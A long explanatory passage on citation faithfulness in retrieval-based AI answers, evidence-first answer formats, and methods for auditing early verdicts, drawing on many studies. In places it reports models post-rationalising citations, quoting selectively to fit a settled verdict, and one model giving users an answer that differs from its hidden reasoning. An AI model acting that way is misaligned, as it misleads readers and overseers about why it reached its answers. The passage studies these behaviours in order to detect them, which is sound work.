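The evidence may also never reach the model. Banerjee and colleagues used a standard search method on questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

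Evidence can get lost between steps when AI models produce a long research report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, several models search and take notes, and an orchestrator model writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each model wrote with what it had received, and traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link or relying on a note that had none. These shares are approximate because the automatic method agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences. Still, they suggest that many badly cited claims in these reports could be fixed with a better link, without changing the conclusion.

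### Links chosen after the sentence

A source can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim. They call it faithful if the document also helped to cause the claim. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing from retrieved documents.)

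Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have generated the answer first and then found a page to support it. If it cites a page about Berlin's nightlife instead, it probably picked the page only because it contains the word "Berlin".

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that normally writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited.

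The higher figure is the success rate of a deliberate trick on one model. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that are unfaithful, "up to 57%", but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

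Khan and Bhuyan also added a control with no planted words, which matters when the doctored document is one that the answer already cites for something else. Without the planted words, 100% of such documents appeared somewhere in the answer's citations, compared with 79% to 90% after the planting. The high rate after planting is therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

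They ran the same test on three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web-based questions. This isn't surprising, because the rewards didn't depend on whether an agent cited the passage it had used.

A citation that moves like this shows that the model chooses links partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the article about Ledger both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the claim's words are planted in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

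Research on models' internal workings also suggests that citing is partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the network's internal state from one run into the other, then measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation or end the sentence. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The network's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

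When the researchers amplified the parts of the network involved in citing, they recovered more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. They located these parts using one small model and very short documents, so the mechanism may differ in other models or with longer documents.

A link chosen by matching names can easily lead to a page that contradicts the claim. The engineer's report mentions the right bridge and the right year, so this kind of matching would select it whether the answer was "Yes" or "No".

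### Five ways to get the same "No"

Suppose the search about the footbridge returned the engineer's report and one other page, and a tester can edit both and repeat the question many times. The table shows the answer the model would usually give if a simple version of each explanation were true.

| How the "No" arose | Report's "2 March" changed to "9 March" | Other page removed | Both pages removed | Reasons requested first |
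| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model trusted its memory of the closure over the report | "No", reopened 9 March | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| The other page, a newspaper forecast of a June reopening, outweighed the report | "No", reopened 9 March | "Yes" | Declines to answer | "No" |
| The other page, a notice closing the path to the bridge throughout May, justified the "No", but the summary didn't cite it | "No", reopened 9 March | "Yes" | Declines to answer | "No" |
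| The model wrote everything from memory, and a later step added the link | "No", reopened 2 March | "No" | "No", reopened 2 March | "No" |
| The model committed to "No" before comparing the dates | "No", reopened 9 March | "No" | Varies | "Yes" |

Changing the date in the report by a week doesn't affect the correct verdict, but it tests whether the model took the date from there. If the summary still gives the original date, 2 March, the link probably doesn't show where the date came from.

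Removing a page tests whether it influenced the verdict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this, the probability of a claim with a document present minus its probability with the document removed. For the newspaper page and the verdict "No", it is

score = p("No" | report and newspaper) − p("No" | report only)

If the model answers "No" 90% of the time with both pages and 10% with the report alone, the newspaper's score is 0.80. The report's score can be negative. If removing it raises the share of "No" answers from 60% to 95%, its score is −0.35, which means the report did affect the model's answers but something else outweighed it. A score near zero is harder to interpret. Two pages that state the same fact can each score zero because either is enough to produce the answer, so the tester should also remove them together.

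The newspaper forecast and the notice about the path produce the same results in every test. The experiments identify which page led to the "No", but someone still has to judge whether that page justified the answer. The forecast was wrong about the reopening. The notice is a good reason to answer "No" even though the engineer's report is accurate, and the only fault in that case is that the answer doesn't cite the notice.

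Asking the question without the documents is a simple test of memory, but some models will decline to answer. In that case, the tester can replace the bridge's name with an invented one in the question and both pages. If the verdict changes to "Yes", the model's memory of the real bridge probably caused the original verdict.

A failure can have more than one of these causes. A model might answer "No" without any documents, and "Yes" when it has both pages and gives its reasons first. In that case, the wrong guess came from memory, and answering first kept the model from using the dates in the report to correct it. Asking for reasons first would fix the verdict, even though the order of the answer didn't cause the mistaken belief.

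## Evidence-first formats: what they fix and what they cost

A model that gives its reasons first can still take those reasons from memory. If it remembers that the Ellerby footbridge closed in January 2019, it can write a paragraph about the closure and conclude "No" without using the engineer's report. Evidence-first formats therefore require something more specific before the verdict, such as exact quotations, line numbers or a judgement on each document.

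Evidence-first formats also make the model write more, and some require several calls to the model. When one of them improves the answers, the extra text or calls may be the reason, rather than the order.

### Quotations before the answer

The simplest version needs only a prompt. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends it for documents longer than 20,000 tokens. The model copies out the relevant passages word for word, numbers them, and then answers using only those passages. If it finds none, it has to say so. For the footbridge, the output might be:

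> 1. "The footbridge opened to the public on 3 June 2018." (council notice)
> 2. "The footbridge closed for repairs on 10 January 2019 and reopened on 2 March. It has not closed since." (engineer's report)
>
> Answer: Yes. According to quotation 2, the footbridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since.

Software can search the documents for each quotation, so an invented one is easy to catch. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a question-answering system for research papers. Its prompt also requires an entry for every document, with an empty list where nothing is relevant.

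Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) reports an early test in which Claude Instant 1.2 answered multiple-choice questions about passages in very long documents. The researchers tried four prompts, each with and without a scratchpad for relevant quotations. The scratchpad improved accuracy in every comparison and slowed the model only a little. Claude 2, a stronger model, improved from 93.9% to 96.1% with the best prompt, but that prompt also included worked examples. The test only compared using quotations with not using them, and it measured only whether the answers were right.

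Listing only the line numbers of the evidence may be enough to improve accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues had models list the numbers of the supporting lines and then answer. Compared with a prompt for the answer alone, this raised accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on book text of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GPT-OSS-120B didn't benefit. On an easier test made of unrelated facts, the models had little room to improve because they were already right almost every time.

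A few line numbers add very little text, so longer written reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain. But the prompt that asked for line numbers also differed in telling the model to rely entirely on the text and allowing it to answer "NA". Each text length had only 16 placements of the key fact, so the gain at any one length depends on few questions.

Elbakian and Carton did reverse the order, and GPT-4 was slightly less accurate on several tasks when it quoted evidence before answering. The documents in their study were much shorter, so quoting first may help mainly when the model has to find something in a long text.

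Anthropic now recommends citing sources with a feature built into its developer platform instead of a quote-first prompt. It does so partly because the feature guarantees valid citations, but an answer with valid citations can still give the wrong verdict.

### Selecting passages, then writing from them

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, made quotations the plan for the whole answer. Their method has three steps:

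1. The model selects relevant passages, which can be as short as part of a sentence. Software looks for each one in the documents and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group of passages and the sentences already written.

If Cᵢ is the group of passages for sentence sᵢ, the model writes that sentence with probability p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, Cᵢ). The citation for the sentence is simply Cᵢ, so no later step has to look for a source. For the footbridge, it might work like this:

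| Selected passages | Sentence written from them |
| --- | --- |
| "reopened on 2 March"; "It has not closed since" | The footbridge was open in May 2019, as it had reopened on 2 March and has not closed since. |

The researchers compared a version of this method with ALCE, a prompt that has the model write an answer and cite whole documents as it goes. Both used Gemini. The researchers timed human raters as they judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

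| Task | Sentences supported, ALCE | Sentences supported, passages first | Checking time, ALCE | Checking time, passages first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | 87.6% | 94.4% | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summarising documents | 89.3% | 79.9% | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

The time savings are large, probably because the citations were on average 45 times shorter than ALCE's. Shorter citations also make the support test harder to pass. A sentence from ALCE passes if the support is anywhere in the cited documents, while a passage-first sentence passes only if the support is in a few highlighted words. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often close to the highlighted passage. The model had access to the surrounding text while it wrote, and it sometimes used details from outside the passage it had selected.

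The raters also scored fluency and helpfulness, but not whether the answers were correct. Helpfulness on questions was slightly lower with passages first (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.7). The methods also differed in the number of model calls and the size of the citations, so the gain in support can't be attributed to order.

Some later systems select evidence just as carefully but write a draft first. In *VeriCite* (2025), the model first answers with citations, then decides whether each passage is helpful and extracts evidence from the passages. The model can only answer "Yes" or "No" when judging helpfulness, so this step is also a verdict with no written reasons.

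Saxena and colleagues provide some support for drafting first. In their human evaluation, the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers when the model added citations in a separate pass after drafting, compared with 69% when it cited as it wrote. Raters found citations that were fabricated or from outside the source set in 37% of answers with citations added afterward and 41% of those with citations added during writing. However, on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing produced more accurate citations (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). These comparisons mix methods of different complexity, nearly all built on one 8-billion-parameter model. Still, a second pass seems able to match answers to sources at least as well as citing during writing, without an evidence-first draft.

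### Judging every document before the verdict

Quotation alone lets a model ignore a document that disagrees with it. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to assess every document first. The model labels each one as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, and notes its key fact and the quality of the source. It then names the type of conflict among the documents, such as outdated information or misinformation. Only then does it answer, or refuse because the evidence is insufficient. With a newspaper's forecast added to the footbridge documents, a simplified output might be:

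> - Council notice: partially supports. The footbridge opened on 3 June 2018.
> - Newspaper: partially supports. It expects the footbridge to reopen in June 2019.
> - Engineer's report: supports. The footbridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since.
> - Conflict: outdated information.
>
> Yes. The footbridge reopened on 2 March 2019, earlier than the newspaper had forecast.

The test set had 736 questions, including 128 that the model should refuse because the documents don't answer them. Mishra and colleagues also trained two of their models on the answers alone, using almost the same examples. The table gives the scores under a 40-word prompt. The refusal score combines the share of the model's refusals that were right with the share of those 128 questions that it refused.

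| Model | Extra training | Refusal score | Claims supported and cited | Right conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1.5 | 7.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 79.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assessments and answers | 93.4 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.1 | 3.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers only | 74.3 | 68.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Assessments and answers | 88.1 | 83.8 | 68.6 |

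Training on answers alone accounts for most of the improvement in refusals. Adding the assessments improves refusals by another 14 points and agreement with sources by 14 to 15 points. But neither model was clearly better at reaching the right conclusion than before this training, and Qwen was worse.

The untrained models scored very low for supported claims partly because the short prompt doesn't tell them how to cite. Detailed instructions can evidently replace some training, since an untrained Qwen2.5-32B given a 1,965-word prompt with full instructions scored 85.1, slightly above the trained version's 81.2.

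The answer-only comparison is a better control than most studies of these formats have, but it is imperfect. The models trained on assessments were trained on 3% to 6% more examples and on separate tasks such as judging documents alone, and they wrote about ten times as much. Mishra and colleagues have not yet run a control that teaches the same judgements without the fixed structure. They also did not train a model to answer first and assess the documents afterwards, which would have isolated the effect of the order.

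Taking notes doesn't by itself make a model refuse unanswerable questions. Chain-of-Note prompts a model, without extra training, to take notes on each document before answering. Three models prompted this way refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions.

*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) also has the model answer several times from memory before it condenses the retrieved documents. A smaller model reports any conflict between the two, and the main model then answers using all of this material. In the footbridge example, the reported conflict might be between the January closure in the answers from memory and the March reopening in the documents.

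On one set of questions, this method raised a Llama model's accuracy from 40.3% with ordinary retrieval to 63.9%. Accuracy was still 60.3% without the conflict report and 61.5% without the answers from memory, so most of the gain must come from something else. Condensing the documents is the obvious candidate, but the paper's test of that step is hard to interpret because the scores without it match those of a model with no documents. This suggests that the researchers removed the documents along with the condensing.

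### Drafting in one order and displaying in another

A model can work through the evidence first and still give the reader the verdict at the top. The safest way is to have the model fill in a reason field before an answer field, then have a program print the answer field first. The program only moves text, so it can't change a date or a verdict.

A model can also rewrite the draft as a more polished answer. This is riskier, even if the draft is right:

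| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Draft | The footbridge closed on 10 January 2019, reopened on 2 March and has not closed since. It was therefore open in May. |
| Displayed answer | Yes. The footbridge was open throughout 2019. |

The rewrite kept the verdict, but the sentence after it now contradicts the engineer's report. Given the question Q and the draft D, the model writes the final text F with probability p(F | Q, D). A good draft makes a good final text more likely, but the final text can still drop a condition or even reverse the verdict.

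Three studies give reason to expect such errors. The writing step in Slobodkin and colleagues' method added details that the selected passages didn't contain. Hirsch and colleagues traced most errors in one system's research reports to the model that wrote the final text. Li, Krishnan and Padman saw a model confirm one answer in its hidden reasoning and then give the user another, although in that case the user had challenged it. None of them shows how often an ordinary rewrite changes a correct verdict.

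The final text therefore needs its own check. The checker should compare the final verdict with the draft's, and the final claims with the original documents, because the draft may contain errors too. Anthropic's guide describes such a check, in which Claude looks for a direct quotation to support each claim and removes any claim without one. If a removed claim was the only reason for a "Yes" verdict, the verdict must be removed too.

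### How much of the gain comes from order

Let A be the accuracy of a format. The total gain over a bare verdict is the sum of two effects:

order effect = A(evidence, then verdict) − A(verdict, then evidence)

request effect = A(verdict, then evidence) − A(verdict alone)

The request effect can be large even when the evidence comes after the verdict and so can't inform it. In Chiang and Lee's tests of ChatGPT as a judge, it accounted for most of the improvement. Comparing only bare ratings with ratings that followed an explanation would have greatly overstated the effect of order.

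The order effect can have more than one cause. Any text before the verdict gives the network more steps of computation, even if the text is irrelevant. An experimenter could test whether the evidence itself helps by replacing the selected passages with irrelevant ones of the same length. A method with a second pass also needs to be compared with a different method that uses the same number of calls, as when Xie compared reflexive prompting with a three-answer vote.

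Among the studies of quotations and document assessments, only the one by Elbakian and Carton estimates the effect of order, and its estimate doesn't favour putting evidence first. The strongest evidence for that order comes from arithmetic, where Yu and colleagues asked for the same working before and after the answer. The other formats may well be useful, but their gains were measured for the whole procedure and can't be attributed to order alone.

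### Delay, broken formats and selective quotation

Evidence-first answers can be much longer. Mishra and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 2,495 characters when it assessed the documents first and 254 when trained to give only the answer. Someone who has asked a voice assistant about a bridge won't want to hear the longer version. If the assessments are hidden, the listener doesn't have to hear them but still has to wait while the model generates them.

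Strict formats can also stop a model from answering. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a format called FullCite, which requires an exact quotation after each claim. They tried requesting the format in the prompt, repairing inexact quotations afterwards, and blocking any token that would break the format or misquote the document. The table gives F1 scores for yes/no questions and a measure of overlap with the reference answer for factual ones.

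| Questions | Prompt only | Quotations repaired | Format enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical, yes/no (BioASQ) | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Expert subjects, yes/no (ExpertQA) | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Biomedical, factual (BioASQ) | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| General knowledge, factual (ASQA) | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |

When a model failed the format check, the software let it retry up to three times and then returned a stock message that it couldn't answer. On ASQA, this happened about 40% of the time. Yeginbergen and colleagues dismiss the higher yes/no scores under the simple prompt as an artefact, because the models often left out citations. That is a fair objection if the goal is an answer that readers can check, but leaving out a citation doesn't make a wrong "Yes" right, and the stock messages may explain part of the drop in scores under the stricter format. Since each quotation follows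 its claim, these results show the drawbacks of requiring exact quotation, not of putting evidence first.

Selective quotation is harder to detect. A model that already leans towards "No" can quote "The footbridge closed for repairs on 10 January 2019", stop there, and conclude that the bridge was shut in May. The quotation is accurate, and the conclusion appears to follow from it. A model can also select evidence carelessly without leaning towards either answer. In BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of FullCite's citations went to the first two. Requiring an entry for every document makes omissions easier to see, but a model that has effectively settled its answer can still write assessments to suit it.

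Evidence-first formats have little room to improve answers to simple questions, and the extra writing can mislead the model, as it did in Claude's answer about vampires. If a model can already recall a fact reliably, adding a quotation probably won't make the answer more accurate, though it may still be worth including so that readers can check the answer.

### What readers do with the order

A verdict at the top shows readers what the evidence is meant to support and gives an answer to those who read only one line. It may also make readers less inclined to check. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of where AI summaries appear in online shopping, cites earlier work in which people followed AI advice even when it conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice.

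Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reports a rare randomised comparison. Of 552 US adults, some judged claims with an AI that gave its answer first, and others with one that gave its evidence first. With the AI's help, the answer-first group was right 88.6% of the time and the evidence-first group 92.1%. When participants judged claims without the AI about eight days later, Trattner detected no advantage for the evidence-first group.

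The two conditions differed in more than order, so the 3.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of order alone. In Trattner's proposed protocol for such studies, for example, the evidence-first system also makes people record their own judgement before it reveals the verdict. Making up their own minds could help them as much as seeing the evidence early. The later result is also inconclusive, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the groups were equal.

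Designers call this kind of interruption a cognitive forcing function. According to *VArify* (2026), it may delay the AI's answer, ask for a first judgement or prompt people to consider the risks. These interruptions don't always work. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that earlier studies reduced over-reliance by showing the AI's explanation after people had made their own decision. In its own experiment, explanations that compared the AI's choice with the person's did not reduce over-reliance, perhaps because arguing directly against the person's choice made them too persuasive.

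Requiring people to check something can make them more sceptical. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026) in which verification actions lowered trust in a misleading AI assistant. That is desirable when the assistant is wrong, but the experiment can't show whether people would also distrust a good assistant, because it tested a misleading one.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people who thought aloud while fact-checking often read the evidence and ignored the AI's decision and explanation. For such readers, keeping passages short and precise may matter more than where they appear, as the faster checking in Slobodkin and colleagues' study suggests.

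The evidence on readers is limited. Trattner's comparison measured how well people judged claims, not how well they understood an answer or how often they opened its sources. *Althea* (2026) compares a step-by-step fact-checking assistant with one that gives a summary, but the two differ in how much of the work the AI does as well as in what people see first. There is little basis for claiming that moving a verdict down the page will, by itself, make people check it.

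### Matching the format to the task

The drafting order and the display order are separate choices. The recommendations below are strongest for calculations and weakest for the choices about display.

| Task | How the model should draft | What the reader should see first | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a familiar fact | Answer directly and add a source if needed | Verdict | Extra writing has little to improve |
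| Calculating, or combining several dates | Write the working, then the verdict | Verdict, moved to the top by a program | Order has a large effect in arithmetic |
| Finding a detail in a long document | List quotations or line numbers, then answer | Verdict, with the passage beside it | Accuracy rose for several models, though order was not isolated |
| Labelling a short document | Try both orders on sample cases | Label, with a supporting quotation | Quoting first lowered GPT-4's accuracy on some tasks |
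| Answering from sources that may conflict | Assess every document, then answer or refuse | Verdict, with any disagreement stated | Assessments improved refusals and agreement with sources |
| Writing a long answer with citations | Select passages, write from them, then check each sentence | Main conclusion, with short passages linked to each claim | Short passages cut checking time, but the writing step can add details |
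| Helping someone judge a disputed claim | Gather evidence, then reach a verdict | Evidence and a request for the person's own judgement | One randomised study found better assisted accuracy, with no later benefit detected |

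## How to audit a system for early verdicts and contradicted evidence

An auditor can test for early verdicts and contradicted evidence in five ways. Two of them, hiding the verdict and checking each claim, require only finished answers, so outsiders can run them on a commercial product. For the other three, the auditor must also be able to change the prompt to swap the order, write the start of the answer to supply the verdict, or edit the documents to change the source.

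The right answer should be "Yes" for about half of the yes/no questions in each test. If it is always "Yes", a model that habitually says "No" looks like one that can't reason. Zhang and colleagues' questions about primes had this problem, among others.

### Swapping the order

The auditor asks each question four times, in separate sessions and with the same documents, twice requesting the verdict first and twice the evidence first. Comparing the two answers within each order shows how often the verdict changes by chance.

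Auditors need to repeat each test even at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness in the choice of tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that this setting is not strictly deterministic and that some reasoning models don't accept it. *MemCode* (2026) ran the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the number of right answers varied by up to 13. Two of those runs differed by one right answer overall but by 0.9 percentage points on questions about time, so totals can also hide changes.

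Let a be the probability that a model answers "Yes" to a question verdict-first, and b the probability that it does so evidence-first. Two verdict-first runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two evidence-first runs with probability 2b(1 − b). One run in each order disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). It follows that

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within an order = (a − b)²

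The difference is zero if order has no effect on the question and positive otherwise. Its average over many questions measures how much of the disagreement comes from order.

Here are invented results for 500 yes/no questions, using one run in each order:

| | Evidence-first right | Evidence-first wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict-first right | 380 | 15 |
| Verdict-first wrong | 35 | 70 |

The two orders disagree on 50 questions, or 10%. Suppose the repeats disagree on 32 questions when the verdict comes first and 22 when the evidence comes first, an average of 5.4%. Order then accounts for about 4.6 points of the 10% disagreement. It might completely reverse the verdict on 23 questions, or shift the probability of "Yes" by 0.5 on 92. Without the repeats, the auditor would have attributed all 50 changes to order.

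Accuracy is 79% when the verdict comes first and 83% when the evidence comes first. McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be due to chance, using only the questions answered correctly in one order but not the other. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example of two methods tried on 20 problems. On 9 of the problems, only one method was right, and it was the same method in 8 of those 9. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹, or about 4%.

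If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the 35 to 15 in the invented table would occur about 0.7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. The evidence-first prompt is therefore probably better for questions like these, though the benefit could be small.

Published comparisons often lack the figures needed to tell whether a difference between verdict-first and evidence-first answers is real. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) had models check 500 real-world claims against supplied evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% verdict-first and 72.5% evidence-first, while Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, scored 89.5% verdict-first and 88.0% evidence-first. Each result came from a single run, and the paper doesn't report how many individual verdicts changed, so either gap could be noise.

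The order-swap test shows whether the requested order changes a model's verdicts or their accuracy, but not why. A model whose answer is fixed before it writes anything will pass, even if the reasons behind that answer are bad.

If a model has hidden reasoning, the test may compare only two ways of ordering the displayed answer, because the model can reason before writing either one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports tests in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

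### Hiding the verdict

To test an answer for self-contradiction, the auditor deletes the verdict and any later sentence that repeats it. Someone who hasn't seen the original answer then reads the question and the remaining text, and infers the verdict. For the self-contradicting answer about the Ellerby footbridge, this reader should infer "Yes" from the reopening date, but the deleted verdict was "No".

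The reader needs the options "the evidence conflicts" and "can't tell". Offering them to a judge model may not be enough, because *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges underuse such verdicts even when their instructions explicitly allow them. The auditor should therefore include some texts with mixed or missing evidence to check whether the reader uses these options.

The results of a test of this kind depend on who or what reads the model's reasons. In a large test, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) had 12 judge models compare pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages and give reasons. A program then inferred each judge's verdict from its reasons, using natural language inference, which estimates whether one text implies another. Human readers did the same for a sample of 390 explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, and agreed with the program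 on only 72% of them.

The disagreement between people and the program matters most when the judge's verdict was wrong. People inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of those explanations and the correct verdict from 2%, compared with 70% and 14% for the program. An auditor relying on the program would have found seven times as many explanations that supported the correct verdict instead of the judge's as people did.

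People also agreed with each other on 92% of the 135 explanations that two of them read. The program did especially badly in Yoruba, where it recovered the right label from only 56% of explanations written by humans, compared with 81% to 88% in the other six languages. An auditor should therefore test an automatic reader separately in each language.

The 87% figure also shows that this test would have missed most of the wrong verdicts, because the model's reasons supported them. The test can't show whether the reasons led to the verdict or the model wrote them to fit it.

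Mikhailov and colleagues also checked whether obvious wording, such as a stated preference for one response, revealed the verdicts. When they masked this wording, the program still inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 59.0% of explanations, down from 65.8%. An auditor who leaves such wording in will find fewer contradictions, because the reader can copy the verdict without considering the evidence.

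### Supplying the verdict

In the supplied-verdict test, the auditor writes the first word of the answer, a technique called prefilling, and lets the model continue. One session starts with "Yes" and another with "No". The auditor then checks whether each continuation supports the supplied verdict, corrects it or avoids the question.

If the model defends "Yes" and corrects "No" on the footbridge question, the evidence affects its answer more than the supplied word does. If it defends both, it can justify either verdict, so its explanation isn't evidence that its verdict is correct. If it defends "No" and corrects "Yes", it probably misread the report or has a false belief about the bridge.

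Devasier tried this with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B by fixing the wrong verdict and letting the model fill in the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the supplied verdict and supported the right one. In the rest, it supported the wrong verdict or failed in some other way. Across all cases, 37% had logical errors and 13% had invented facts. In one case, the claim correctly gave 26 October 2020 as the date Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court. The model rejected that date and gave 26 September, although the evidence contained no dates.

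A left-to-right model might behave differently, and a model that corrects the supplied verdict may do so because it didn't generate those words. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that opposed models' usual preferences, for example between independent and blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never identified its own text as inserted. Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything odd. Supplying only "Yes" or "No" avoids an obvious mismatch in style, but the model may still resist a verdict it wouldn't have generated.

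The test can show that a model will defend a verdict, but not how often it commits to one too early in normal use. It also can't be run on some current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which rejects any request that prefills its answer. Telling a model to begin with "No" is a poor substitute, because a model that then argues for "No" may just be following instructions.

### Changing the source

In the source-change test, the auditor edits the passage that decides the question and checks whether the verdict changes to match. For example, the auditor might change the footbridge's reopening date from March to August.

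Each question also needs a harmless edit for comparison, such as changing the date of the bridge's original 2018 opening by one day. Suppose the verdict changes as it should after 82% of decisive edits, but also changes after 6% of harmless ones. The difference of 76 percentage points measures the passage's influence better than 82% alone.

Reversing the meaning of a passage is usually more informative than deleting it. If the auditor deletes the engineer's report, the model can still read in the council notice that the bridge opened in 2018, so "Yes" remains a reasonable guess. A model that keeps its verdict after the deletion may therefore have used the report properly when it was there. Invented names help prevent the model from answering from memory.

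McNemar's test also works for comparing two prompts on the same questions. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models passages containing false answers and compared how often they adopted those answers under different prompts. Under one prompt, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on 22 questions where it hadn't under the standard prompt, and didn't adopt it on 5 where it had. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but it is only 1.9 percentage points across all 902 questions. Auditors should report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

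If the verdict changes to match an edit to the source, the source influenced the verdict. Testing whether the explanation also influenced it requires changing or shortening the reasoning itself. To look for early commitment, the auditor can run the edited documents with the model giving its evidence first, and again with it giving its verdict first. If the verdict matches the edited source only when the evidence comes first, the model can use the passage but fails to do so when it has to answer immediately.

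### Checking claims against saved pages

Web pages change, so the auditor should save each answer with the full text of every cited page at the time. The date, the location, the model's name and any links to particular passages are also worth keeping. A page that the auditor couldn't open belongs in a separate category, because it may support the claim.

A person or a model then splits the answer into claims, and a verifier compares each with the saved pages, using labels like the five in Xu and colleagues' audit. The verdict needs to be one of the claims. The splitting step may discard a bare "No", so the auditor can combine the verdict with the question to make a complete statement, such as "The Ellerby footbridge was not open in May 2019".

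The verifier also needs the definitions used by the people whose labels it should match. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several prompts for GPT-5-mini and found that the benefit came from matching the human labellers' criterion, not from longer instructions. On one set of answers, the better prompt raised agreement by 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

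This test detects claims that the cited page contradicts or doesn't support. It can't show whether the page is correct, whether the model used it, or when the model reached its verdict.

### What the verifier should see

A verifier that reads the model's explanation may accept a wrong claim because the explanation sounds good. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested this in October 2026 with 14 judge models. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. Only the explanation that came with the answer varied.

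On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain, plausible one, a drop of 12.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rejection rate by 13.8 points and arguments written to be persuasive lowered it by 12.5, so explanations had this effect even when they weren't designed to persuade. Generic text that gave no reasons specific to the answer slightly raised the rejection rate.

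The judges also rejected fewer *right* answers when they saw a plain explanation, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They became more willing to accept answers in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

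These judges checked images, so the effect could differ for a verifier that compares text with text. Still, withholding the explanation has little downside. The verifier should see the question, one claim and the saved pages, and a separate reader should handle the hidden-verdict test.

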